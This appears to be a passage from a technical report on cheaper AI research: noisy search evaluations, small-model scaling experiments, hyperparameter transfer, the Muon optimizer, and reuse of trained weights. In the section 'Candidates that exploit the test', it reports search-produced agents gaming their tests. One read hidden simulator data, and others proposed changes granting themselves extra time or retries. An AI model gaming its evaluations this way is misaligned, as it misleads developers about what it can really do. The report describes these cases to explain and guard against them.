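Here μ is the judge's average score for an edit, σ is the uncertainty in that score, and q grows slowly with N. If q is 2, an edit with an average of 9 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 15, which beats the 12 for an edit with an average of 10 and an uncertainty of 1. Uncertain edits are worth trying because the real test that follows can expose a mistake. But the proof assumes that the judge's errors are random, so it doesn't cover a judge that consistently overrates bad advertisements.

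In eight simulated campaigns, with language models playing the customers, TextBO did better than two established methods given the same number of tests. One of them was GEPA, in which a language model uses records of earlier attempts to diagnose problems and rewrite the prompt. The paper *GEPA* reports that, across six tasks, this method scored 6 points higher on average than a common form of reinforcement learning, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

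### Smaller tests and better tests

Searches like GEPA reserve a validation set, a group of problems used only to choose between candidates. *RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) does not use one. In the paper, each method was limited to 1,500 evaluations, each a run of one agent on one problem. GEPA uses 100 to 200 evaluations on each candidate that passes a first check, so it can fully validate only about 7 to 13 candidates. RoboPhD runs three agents on 20 random problems per round, so it can complete about 21 rounds. A language model uses the detailed results to write the next agent. RoboPhD ranks agents by Elo rating, the chess system in which beating a higher-rated opponent earns more points.

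| Task | Starting agent | RoboPhD | Karpathy's method, adapted | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, % solved | 27.8 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 58.5 |
| Database queries, % correct | 52.2 | 64.5 | 60.7 | 60.4 |
| Questions on company filings, % correct | 17.7 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| Cloud scheduling, cost (lower is better) | 96.5 | 90.7 | 87.6 | 89.3 |

RoboPhD won on three of the four tasks. The Elo ratings may not be the reason, since a simpler version that ran two agents per round and kept the winner did about as well. The evidence for small tests is stronger. When Borthwick and colleagues cut the validation sets of the other two methods from 200 problems to 100, results improved in all eight comparisons, because the methods could try more candidates.

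It's surprising that such small tests work. If two agents solve 70% and 69% of all problems, the difference between their scores on 20 random problems has a standard deviation of about 14 points, so one round is almost useless for telling which is better. Borthwick and colleagues simulated three agents with success rates of 70%, 69% and 68%. After 30 rounds of 20 problems, the best agent had the highest rating in 47% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. With 10 rounds of 60 problems, the figure was 52%, but they accept the worse choices that come with smaller rounds in exchange for more attempts.

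A test can also become useless because the agents have become too good for it. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the evaluators evolve together with the agents. For coding, the evaluator is an agent that reviews code, which takes less compute than running all the tests. During each period of the search, one reviewer stays fixed and grades all the coding agents. Meanwhile, the search develops other reviewers and checks them against a fixed set of patches with known outcomes. At the end of the period, the best reviewer takes over, and the search deletes every score that depended on the old one.

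After deleting scores, the search has to grade some agents again. It regrades only the agents it returns to, and each interval between deletions is longer than the last. If the intervals double, regrading takes at most twice as many evaluations as the search itself.

On Polyglot, this search reached a success rate of 71.7%, compared with 69.9% for a search with a fixed evaluator, and used 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. For grading mathematical proofs, it found a better grader at a third of the search cost. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, it reached 82.1%, compared with 75.0%. The two searches did about equally well there for the same number of tokens, but the fixed-evaluator search then stalled while the other kept improving. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* also describes a run on reviewing scientific papers in which an open model did much of the work.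 The cost of search tokens fell by a factor of about 13, with results close to those of the stronger model alone. That saving comes from using a cheaper model, and Nic Lane, one of the researchers, called it "a narrow result".

### When the best score is luck

A developer who uses a noisy test to choose among many candidates tends to pick a lucky one. Suppose a developer tests 100 changes that have no effect, and repeated tests of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 0.5%. The highest of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of these changes would appear to be about a 1.25% improvement. With 16 changes, the best would appear to be about a 0.9% improvement.

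If the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the share:

real share of the lead = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of the true effects and e is the noise of the test. The lead is the winner's advantage over the average candidate. If s and e are both 0.5%, half of the lead is real. If s is only 0.1% and e is still 0.5%, about 4% of the lead is real. Luck accounts for more of the lead late in a search, when candidates differ less.

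Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving mathematics problems. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of new versions were improvements. When Hu and Tang used 16 problems to choose between versions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those problems than on 600 new ones. With 256 problems, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

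Fu and colleagues had the same problem on a set of computer terminal tasks. The agent that scored highest during their search solved 19 of 50 tasks, compared with 14 for the starting agent. But in three repeats on the full set of 89 tasks, the top scorer averaged 28.1% and the starting agent 29.2%. The agent that the judge ranked first had solved 18 of 50 during the search but averaged 36.7% in the repeats. The judge had noticed from the code that the top scorer's main new feature was switched off by default. This was one search, but it suggests that reading the code can catch errors that don't show up in a noisy score.

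The usual remedy is to test promising candidates again. This can be expensive because noise falls only with the square root of the number of tests, so cutting it to a fifth takes 25 tests. Suppose the invented developer, who has 96 worthless candidates and four that each bring a 1% gain, uses a test with noise of 0.5%. About 15 worthless candidates and three or four good ones will appear to gain more than 0.5%. The developer runs four new tests on each of these and keeps those whose new average is above 0.5%. That leaves about 3.3 good candidates and, in one search out of three, a worthless one. The search now costs about $1,670 instead of $1,000, and each real 1% gain costs about $508 instead of $250.

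Hu and Tang found that retesting the starting and current instructions on 64 unused problems removed the average error in the reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. They also tried several stricter rules for accepting changes, including one that picked the winner on half of the problems and confirmed it on the other half, but none reliably led to better final instructions than keeping whatever scored higher. A possible reason is that when a search reuses the same problems, a version that scored well by luck is hard to beat, which already keeps out many bad changes and perhaps some good ones. Noisy tests may therefore harm the search less than they harm the developer's estimate of its gains, which would help explain why RoboPhD's small tests worked.

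### Candidates that exploit the test

Retesting won't catch a candidate that scores well for the wrong reason, because it will score well every time. In the cloud-scheduling task, an agent has to decide when to rent cheap computers that may become unavailable. Borthwick and colleagues found that their version of Karpathy's method had produced an agent that read future availability from the simulator's memory. Its cost of 85.4 was lower than that of any legitimate solution. They had to redesign the task so that agents could no longer reach the simulator's internal data. Fu and colleagues also saw proposed changes that gave the agent more time or more retries in its own test, and blocked them by restricting which files the search could edit.

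Learned judges have weaknesses too. In the experiments of Iacob and colleagues, a reviewer from the search with a fixed evaluator accepted papers written by AI 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as papers by people. A search that relies on such a reviewer can score well by producing papers the reviewer tends to accept, whether or not they are good. To correct this, they collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and agreed with the real decisions 80% of the time. The lenient reviewer was more accurate overall, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have kept the reviewer that was easier to exploit.

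## Testing ideas on small models first

When testing a change would mean training a large model, a developer can try it on small models first. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of training data, and developers usually increase the two in step, so a model a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth of the compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, calculate that one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. However, it is hard to know whether a change that helps the small model would also help the large one.

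### Forecasting a large run from small ones

The developer trains models of several sizes with the old method and with the new one, then fits a curve to each set of losses. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a common form:

L(C) = E + A ÷ C^α

L is loss, C is training compute, and A and α describe how loss falls as compute grows. The formula is the scaling law from the first section plus a floor, E, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute. The developer extends both curves to the size of the planned run and compares them there. Before adopting the change, the developer trains one or two models of intermediate size and checks that their losses lie close to the curves.

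Small runs say little about the floor, and a long extrapolation depends heavily on it. Here are two invented curves with different floors:

| Compute | Loss if the floor is 1.8 | Loss if the floor is 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.800 | 2.800 |
| 100 | 2.633 | 2.629 |
| 10,000 | 2.379 | 2.356 |

A little noise in the first three runs would make the curves impossible to tell apart. At 10,000 units, the gap between them is equivalent to using about 1.7 times as much compute, so a developer could easily mistake a fitting error for a large improvement. When Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to separate sets of 128 runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it.

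Lourie and colleagues also tried the procedure on the question of whether normalisation layers should come before or after each main block of a network. These layers keep the numbers inside the network at a manageable size, and the field had taken nearly three years to settle where to put them. Using models of up to 134 million parameters, and about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs, they reached the accepted answer, "before". But the forecast for much larger models depended on whether the two designs shared a floor. "Before" stayed ahead if they did, but "after" eventually won if each had its own. They chose "before" partly because it was also much easier to tune.

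Careful forecasts can be accurate even for much larger training runs. According to *About Delphi*, Marin, an open research project, registered a forecast before training a model with 25 billion parameters. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of it. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team then forecast a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and the actual loss was lower. Registering a forecast in advance makes it more convincing because nobody can pick the best-fitting curve afterwards.

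An error of 0.2% is still large compared with most single improvements. If ten times the compute lowers loss by 11%, as in the first section's example, then lowering loss by 0.2% has the same effect as about 4% more compute. The forecast could show that a run is going wrong, but it couldn't confirm a 1% gain in compute efficiency. Comparing two methods may be somewhat more precise, since errors that affect both forecasts equally cancel out.

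### Carrying settings to a larger model

A comparison is fair only if every model has good hyperparameters. The most important is usually the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Its best value normally changes with model size, and searching for it by repeatedly training the largest models would take too much compute. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) introduced muTransfer, a procedure that finds the learning rate on a small model and copies it to a large one. It is named after the maximal update parametrization (μP) that makes it work.

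The problem comes from width, the number of units in each layer. A unit in a hidden layer adds up signals from all the units in the layer before it. Adam, a common algorithm for adjusting the weights, changes each weight by a similar amount per step whatever the width. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the width. One training step has about 16 times the effect in a layer with 4,096 units as in a layer with 256. Dividing the wider layer's learning rate by 16 cancels the difference.

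Lowering the learning rate for the whole model would cause a different problem. The input weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers, don't add up more signals in a wider model, so they would barely learn. μP therefore treats the parts of the model differently. When the model becomes 16 times as wide, the settings change as follows:

| Part of the model | Learning rate, usual method | Learning rate, μP | Variance of starting weights, usual method | Variance of starting weights, μP |
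|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights | same | same | same | same |
| Hidden weights | same | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 |
| Output weights | same | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 | ÷ 256 |

With these changes, a training step has about the same effect in every layer at any width, so the best base learning rate stays about the same. In a simple image-recognition network, the best learning rate under the usual method changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. Under μP, the best value at a width of 128 was also the best at 8,192.

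To tune BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters, Yang, Hu and colleagues tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, whereas trying every combination at full size would have taken 256 training runs. With the settings they found, BERT-large had a lower loss than an already well-tuned version (1.683 against 1.731). For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, they searched on a model with 40 million, which used 7% as much compute as the final training run. The large model did about as well as a published one twice its size, although a different form of attention and higher numerical precision may explain part of this result.

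muTransfer doesn't cover every setting. *Tensor Programs V* excludes those that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), later research found that the method helps mainly early in training unless developers also adjust weight decay. Transfer to models with more layers is less certain than transfer to wider ones. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes continuing disagreement about it, and reports that the learning rate didn't transfer in a newer design called nGPT until researchers worked out a special version of the rules. So a new architecture may need new rules before small tests of it are reliable.

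Newer recipes also adjust for the amount of training data. Marin multiplies the learning rate by (T₀ ÷ T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is the number in a reference run. Its 25-billion-parameter model trained on about 250 times as many tokens as the reference, so this factor reduced the learning rate to about a fifth. Other developers find the best learning rate at several small sizes, fit a curve and extend it to larger sizes.

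Small models need a lot of tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, the losses didn't follow a usable scaling law. A law appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore find a combination that good 28% of the time at the smaller size and 73% at the larger one. A developer who tries only a few settings may reject a good idea because the settings were poor. Even 256 runs at each of four sizes from 4 to 34 million parameters would take only about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run.

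### Screening a hundred ideas

Suppose a developer tests 100 ideas, each with one thousandth of the compute of a full training run, then retests the best ten with one twentieth each. The first round uses 0.1 of a full run's compute and the second uses 0.5, for a total of 0.6. Testing every idea at full size would take 100 full runs. The models in the first round would be about a thirtieth of the full size, and those in the second between a quarter and a fifth.

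The screen can miss some good ideas and still be worthwhile. If four of the 100 ideas work and the screen misses one, each success takes 0.2 of a full run's compute, compared with 25 full runs when every test is full-sized. Noise adds to the compute needed because small gains take repeated runs to detect. With the scaling law from the first section, a 1% saving in compute lowers a loss of 3.28 by only about 0.0016. The contest that Prime Intellect gave its agents required eight runs to establish a margin of about that size. Running each of the first 100 tests eight times would raise the total from 0.6 to 1.3 full runs, still far below the 100 needed to test every idea at full size.

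But this assumes the lost idea is worth no more than the others. If the ideas that help large models most show no benefit on small ones, screening saves much less compute for the same amount of improvement.

### When small models pick the wrong winner

Magnusson and colleagues measured how often results from small models correctly predict which training data is better for larger ones. They trained 1,050 models of up to a billion parameters on 25 collections of text. For any two collections, the one that gave better results at 150 million parameters was also better at a billion about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods of predicting the better collection by fitting and extending curves were no more accurate for the same compute. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that changes in training data generally had similar effects on models with 57 million and 760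 million parameters, although the smaller ones used 175 times less compute. Neither study went beyond about a billion parameters, so both are weaker evidence about the largest models.

Some reversals come from poor settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a public collection of text with a version from which they had removed more duplicates. On a model with 125 million parameters, the original won at one common learning rate, and the stricter version won at a slightly higher one. They explain this with an approximation for a single training step:

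change in loss ≈ −a × η + b × η²

η is the learning rate, a measures how well the data moves the model in the right direction, and b reflects the curvature of the loss, which can make a large step overshoot. When η is tiny, a decides which data looks better. At ordinary values, b can reverse the order. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their small models with a very low learning rate. The resulting ranking of 23 data recipes had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking for billion-parameter models tuned separately for each recipe.

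In other cases, the best choice does change with scale. Developers often filter web text and keep only what looks most useful. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that small runs did best with the top 3%, while larger runs needed more. Based on its fitted curves, the best share at 10²³ operations was 10% for one collection and 30% for another. By the same curves, a developer who tested filters at one thousandth of the full compute would keep too little text, by a factor of 2.6 for the first collection and 5.6 for the second. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) for the stronger result that, with enough compute, not filtering at all is best.

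### Abilities and methods that need scale

A small model may be unable to do the task that a change is meant to improve. Marin's models scored close to chance on standard tests until training reached about 10²¹ operations, even though the probabilities they gave to the right answers were already rising. If the probability of a right answer rises from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 40%, the score doesn't change, so developers can measure the probability instead. This let Magnusson and colleagues predict which of two datasets would be better for two programming tests in about 80% of pairs, using models that could hardly solve any of the problems. The same measure didn't help them predict accuracy on two mathematics tests.

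Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast a model's score on a task in two steps. They predict the loss on that task from model and data size, then predict the score from the loss. The second step can fail because not every task improves with scale. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some scores level off or get worse while overall loss falls smoothly. Lourie and colleagues trust loss as a guide to ability only when the training data stays the same, so small tests are more reliable for new architectures and optimizers than for new data.

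A method can also help large models without helping small ones. Suppose a new method needs 25% more compute than the old one at one thousandth of full scale, making it 0.8 times as efficient, but this ratio grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. At full scale, the new method would be 2.7 times as efficient, yet it would fail a test at a single small scale. With a second test at one ten-thousandth of full scale, researchers would see the ratio rise from 0.53 to 0.8 between the two scales, which is a reason to keep the idea for the next round.

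Some of the most important methods in AI seem to help more at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the Transformer, the standard design for language models, with an older design. They found that its advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold even within their small experiments. Forethought cites two studies in which mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, also gained more as compute grew. Forethought suspects the same of reinforcement learning, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, but there is no clean measurement.

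### Muon's path from small to large models

Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, began in the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants in the speedrun try to train a model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. AdamW, long the standard optimizer, scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon works on the weights of a layer as a whole. It averages recent updates, then evens out the average's size across directions. If the average would move the weights a hundred times as far in one direction as in another, Muon moves them about equally far in both.

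Muon needed changes before it worked well in large models. *MuonAll* (2025) reports that researchers added weight decay and adjusted the size of the updates, then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that plain Muon did worse as models grew, while a modified version stayed consistent. Kimi K2 was trained with another variant, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon.

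Studies disagree about how much compute Muon saves. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs about half as much compute as AdamW at every size tested. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) puts the advantage at 1.55-fold and finds that it stays nearly constant as compute grows. But *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) finds that the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers shrinks from 1.4-fold at 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion.

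Poor tuning of AdamW probably explains part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues doubled AdamW's speed on a small model just by choosing a better learning rate than the one in a widely used recipe. They also found that two other optimizers outperformed Muon when models trained on much more data, and that the optimizers' ranking could change late in a run, as the learning rate fell. A developer who stops runs early may therefore choose the wrong optimizer.

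Faster learning per token doesn't always mean faster training, either. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons with equal data. But after equal training time, AdamW was ahead on language models, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of its training time. Better implementations can cut the extra computation to less than 10%, according to earlier work that Wen and colleagues cite.

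Muon, the optimizer found in the speedrun, proved useful in models thousands of times larger, but developers still have to test how much it helps in their own. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese language models, first compared Muon with AdamW on about 25 billion tokens. Training was steadier with Muon, so the full run used it for most of the weights and AdamW for the rest.

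## Reusing trained weights

A developer who has found good settings on a small model still has to train the large one, usually from random weights. But there may already be a model that has learned much of what the large one has to learn, and copying its weights takes almost no compute. The developer then needs compute only for the additional training.

### What the weights hold

What a neural network has learned is spread across its weights, with no separate store of facts. A language model's pre-training loss is the average of

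−ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 80% gives 0.22. A model can only get a low average over trillions of tokens if its weights capture a lot about grammar, facts and the way arguments run. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, puts it simply: pre-training gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the scaffold lets it apply the knowledge.

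Much of what a model learns in training is useful beyond the original data. Python programs, for example, contain English comments and function names, so a model trained on English text has already learned part of what is needed to predict them. Further training on the new data, called fine-tuning, only has to supply the rest.

### How much data pre-training replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured this benefit at OpenAI. They trained some models on Python alone, and others first on English text and then on Python. When Python data were scarce, the results fitted a power law:

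D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

- D_T is the effective data transferred, meaning the extra Python that a model of the same size, trained only on Python, would need to reach the same loss.
- D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning. Both amounts are in characters.
- N is the number of parameters, without those that represent the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.
- k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

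For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel, N^β is about 774 and D_F^α is about 9.7, so D_T is 19,000 × 774 × 9.7, or about 142 million characters. Pre-training on English effectively multiplies the Python data by about 475. The measured curves for this case show a factor closer to 1,000, so the law is only a rough guide to a single model.

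With ten times as much Python, D_T rises only to about 215 million characters, and the multiplier falls to about 72. With ten times as many parameters instead, D_T rises to about 340 million, so larger models benefit more from the same pre-training. When half of the pre-training text was code in other programming languages, the fitted constants give a D_T of about 545 million characters for the original case, nearly four times the value for English alone.

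Reusing trained weights can save data without saving compute. Hernandez and colleagues found that fine-tuning on their smallest dataset needed two to five times fewer passes through the data than training from scratch. But with about 10 billion characters of Python, fine-tuning and training from scratch reached a similar best loss for a given amount of compute. These comparisons leave out the compute used for pre-training.

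*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later added a "transfer gap" to the law, the part of the loss that no amount of pre-training on the original data removes. If the gap is half of the loss that training could still remove, unlimited pre-training can remove only the other half, and reducing the gap itself requires training on the new data. For image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that the amount of pre-training data had the largest effect on the final task, followed by model size, while the amount of fine-tuning data had a fairly modest effect. This favours training one base model well and having many developers adapt it.

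### When pre-training gets in the way

The power law holds only while new data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as less than a tenth of what the model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. When data are plentiful, pre-training could make performance worse. Million-parameter models given more than 100 million characters of Python performed better when trained from scratch than when pre-trained on English. The pre-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size can use.

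They call this ossification. The weights have settled into an arrangement that suits English, and training on Python doesn't fully undo it. Randomly initialized weights don't have this problem. The effect appeared in small models, which probably have less room to add new patterns while keeping the old ones, and large models may behave differently. The team used settings tuned for training on English from scratch, so better settings might have prevented the effect.

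### One long run through many changes of design

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a computer game for two teams of five. The team kept changing the network, its inputs and the training process, and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. Starting again after each change would have taken months. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the alternative, which they call surgery. They built the new network, copied the old weights into it, and set the additional weights so that, wherever possible,

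new network's choice probabilities = old network's choice probabilities

for every situation in the game. Suppose a unit in the old network calculates 2a + 3b from two inputs, and the new version of the game adds a third input, c. The new unit can start as 2a + 3b + 0c. It gives the same output as before, so the system loses no skill, and further training can then change the zero. For some changes to the game an exact match was impossible, and the team made do with an approximate one.

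The team performed more than 20 successful surgeries on the system in ten months and made many failed attempts. They switched OpenAI Five to a newer version of the game eight days before it beat the world champions, which was far too little time to train a new system from scratch. The whole run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute (one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations).

To check the method, Berner and colleagues trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final design. It took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days. Twenty runs of that size would have taken 40 months and used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, about four times as much as the run with surgery. This comparison overstates the saving, because a team that had to restart each time would have combined several changes in each run, and early versions didn't need training to championship level.

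But Rerun also beat the final version of OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games, with a fifth of the compute, and was still improving when the team stopped it. The older system had levelled off at a lower skill. Its weights had been trained through a year of changing rules and designs, and some of that history seems to have limited its skill. Surgery was a good way to find the design, but training from scratch produced a better final system. The two runs together used 920 petaflop/s-days, still less than a third of the compute for 20 restarts.

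### New agents from old ones

Surgery requires the new network to resemble the old one. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues looked for a way to transfer what one agent has learned to another with a different design. They worked mainly with ten Atari games.

They first tried the simple case of keeping the same design. They took an agent that had trained for 200 million frames of play, replaced its old optimizer with Adam, lowered the learning rate and changed how it learned from delayed rewards. After 20 million more frames, it matched an agent trained from scratch with Adam for 400 million. On one chip, this took a few hours instead of a week. Counting the original training, the total was 220 million frames, which reduces the saving from 95% to 45%. The lower learning rate was essential, since continuing at the old rate brought no improvement.

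For a new design, they developed a method called QDagger, in which the old agent acts as a teacher:

1. The new agent, or student, trains on a stored record of the teacher's play. It learns to predict rewards and to make the same choices as the teacher.
2. The student then plays by itself, and the teacher's choices serve as corrections in the situations that the student reaches.
3. The weight on copying the teacher gradually falls to zero, so that the student can become better than the teacher.

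During training, the student minimises

error in predicted rewards + λ × disagreement with the teacher

where λ is the weight that falls to zero. In the main test, each teacher had trained for 400 million frames and each student trained for 10 million. The students outperformed their teachers in 75% of runs. The same kind of agent, trained from scratch for 10 million frames, reached only about 39% of the teacher's score. Five earlier methods fell short of the teacher, and some collapsed once its guidance ended. Step 3 matters as well. When the team kept λ fixed in a separate experiment, the student improved on its teacher but soon stopped making progress.

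The savings were smaller when the new design was already efficient. A student with a larger network and a better algorithm needed 50 million frames to come close to what the same design reached from scratch in 100 million. In a simulator for steering balloons in the stratosphere, the teacher had trained for 40 days on many machines. One student surpassed the teacher after 10 to 12 hours, while no agent trained from scratch for that long matched the teacher. But fine-tuning the teacher worked better than training a student, probably because the teacher's weights retained what it had learned from a wider region than the simulator covered.

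Reuse can also change which candidate looks best. The algorithm DrQ beat Rainbow when both trained briefly from scratch, but Rainbow won when both started from a teacher and in long runs from scratch. This is only one pair of algorithms, but it suggests that tests from a warm start might predict long-run results better than short tests from random weights.

### From a dense model to a mixture of experts

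A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only some of them, so it can hold more knowledge without using much more compute per token. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) turned existing dense models into mixture-of-experts models. It replaced half of the blocks that process tokens individually with sets of typically 32 experts, each an exact copy of the original block. It copied all the other weights, initialized the router randomly, and continued training. The copies gradually diverge because they receive different tokens.

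Raising a dense image model's score on a standard test by one percentage point took extra training equal to 58% of the original training time. When the model was first converted to a mixture-of-experts model, the same gain took 13%. Two converted language models beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on a set of language tasks after about 50% additional training. A mixture-of-experts model trained from scratch needed about 120% of the original dense model's compute to catch up with a converted one.

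Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found a less favourable pattern in more recent designs. They describe the loss as

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ is the number used after the conversion, E is the loss floor, and the other symbols are positive constants. Training the dense model on more tokens lowers the loss at the start of the second stage, but it also shrinks the exponent of D₂, so further training helps less. For example, if the exponent shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, ten times as much training after the conversion removes 17% of the loss above the floor instead of 21%. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a well-trained block are already close to a good solution and do not easily become different enough from each other.

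They also estimate when training from scratch becomes more efficient. Converting a dense model with 100 million parameters is better up to a little over 20 billion additional tokens. With a billion parameters, the limit is only about 4 billion. A common rule is to train a model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 billion for the larger model, so its limit comes after a fifth of a normal training run. This is much earlier than Komatsuzaki and colleagues found, who also saw about the same benefit in an image model however long the dense version had trained. The two teams used different designs and training methods, so a developer can't rely on either limit without a small test. If the limit does keep falling with size, conversion will help little in the largest training runs.

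### Distillation

Distillation transfers knowledge to a new model through the old model's outputs instead of its weights. The usual purpose is to produce a small model that takes less compute to run. In ordinary training, a model that reads "she poured the tea into the" learns only that the next word was "cup". In distillation, a large teacher might give "cup" 60%, "mug" 25% and small probabilities to other words, and the small student learns to match all of these. Its loss for each token is

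−Σ p(w) × ln q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for the word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Ordinary training is the special case in which p is 1 for the actual next word and 0 for all others.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) tested when distillation saves compute. Its teacher and student models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. The teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. A better teacher helped up to a point, beyond which it made the student worse, because a weak student couldn't match its more complicated predictions. So the strongest available teacher may be the wrong choice, and it also takes the most compute to run.

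When ordinary training had enough data and compute, distillation never led to a lower loss. Distillation was more efficient only when the amount of student training was below a threshold that grew with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or had other uses.

In an invented example, a student model with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, using a teacher with 7 billion parameters that was trained on 140 billion tokens. Training a model takes about three times as much compute per token as running it. If running a billion parameters on a billion tokens takes 1 unit of compute, training the student takes 300 units, running the teacher on the student's data takes 700, and training the teacher took 2,940.

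| What the developer counts | Units per student | Tokens the student could train on without a teacher for the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| Student only, using saved outputs of the teacher | 300 | 100 billion |
| Student and running the teacher | 1,000 | 333 billion |
| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's training | 1,294 | 431 billion |
| The same, plus all of the teacher's training | 3,940 | 1,313 billion |

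Even if the teacher is already trained, running it takes compute. To break even, the student has to learn as much from 100 billion tokens as it would from 333 billion without a teacher, unless the teacher's outputs are already saved. This is possible because a small model gains less and less from additional text. If the developer has to train the teacher for this one student, the student has to learn as much as it would from 13 times as much text without a teacher.

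### Shared weights in architecture search

Reuse can also reduce the compute needed to test new designs. In architecture search, a program looks for a good network design, and the obvious way to test each candidate is to train it from random weights. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, which puts all the candidates inside one large network. Each candidate is a path through this network and uses the weights along that path, so training one candidate also trains parts of many others. A second network, the controller, proposes paths and learns from their scores. Training 1,000 candidates separately at 10 hours each would take 10,000 hours. If the shared network took 100 hours, the search would take 110 hours, including 10 to train the winner by itself.

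To show that the controller was useful, the developers of ENAS compared its designs with random ones. On a language task, the chosen design had a perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of 55.8, against 81.2 for a random design. On an image task, the error rates were 4.23% for one kind of design and 3.54% for another, against 5.86% and 6.77% for random designs of the same kinds. But each comparison is between the winner of a long search and a single random design. It would be fairer to let random search try many designs too.

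*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li, 2019) made that comparison on the same two tasks. Random search that stopped weak candidates early did at least as well as ENAS, and random search with shared weights did better than the early-stopping version. This evidence supports sharing weights more than it supports the controller. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) also reports that reusing weights shortens the search, but questions the benefit for recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time. It adds that random search did well partly because people had already limited the choices to designs that tend to work.

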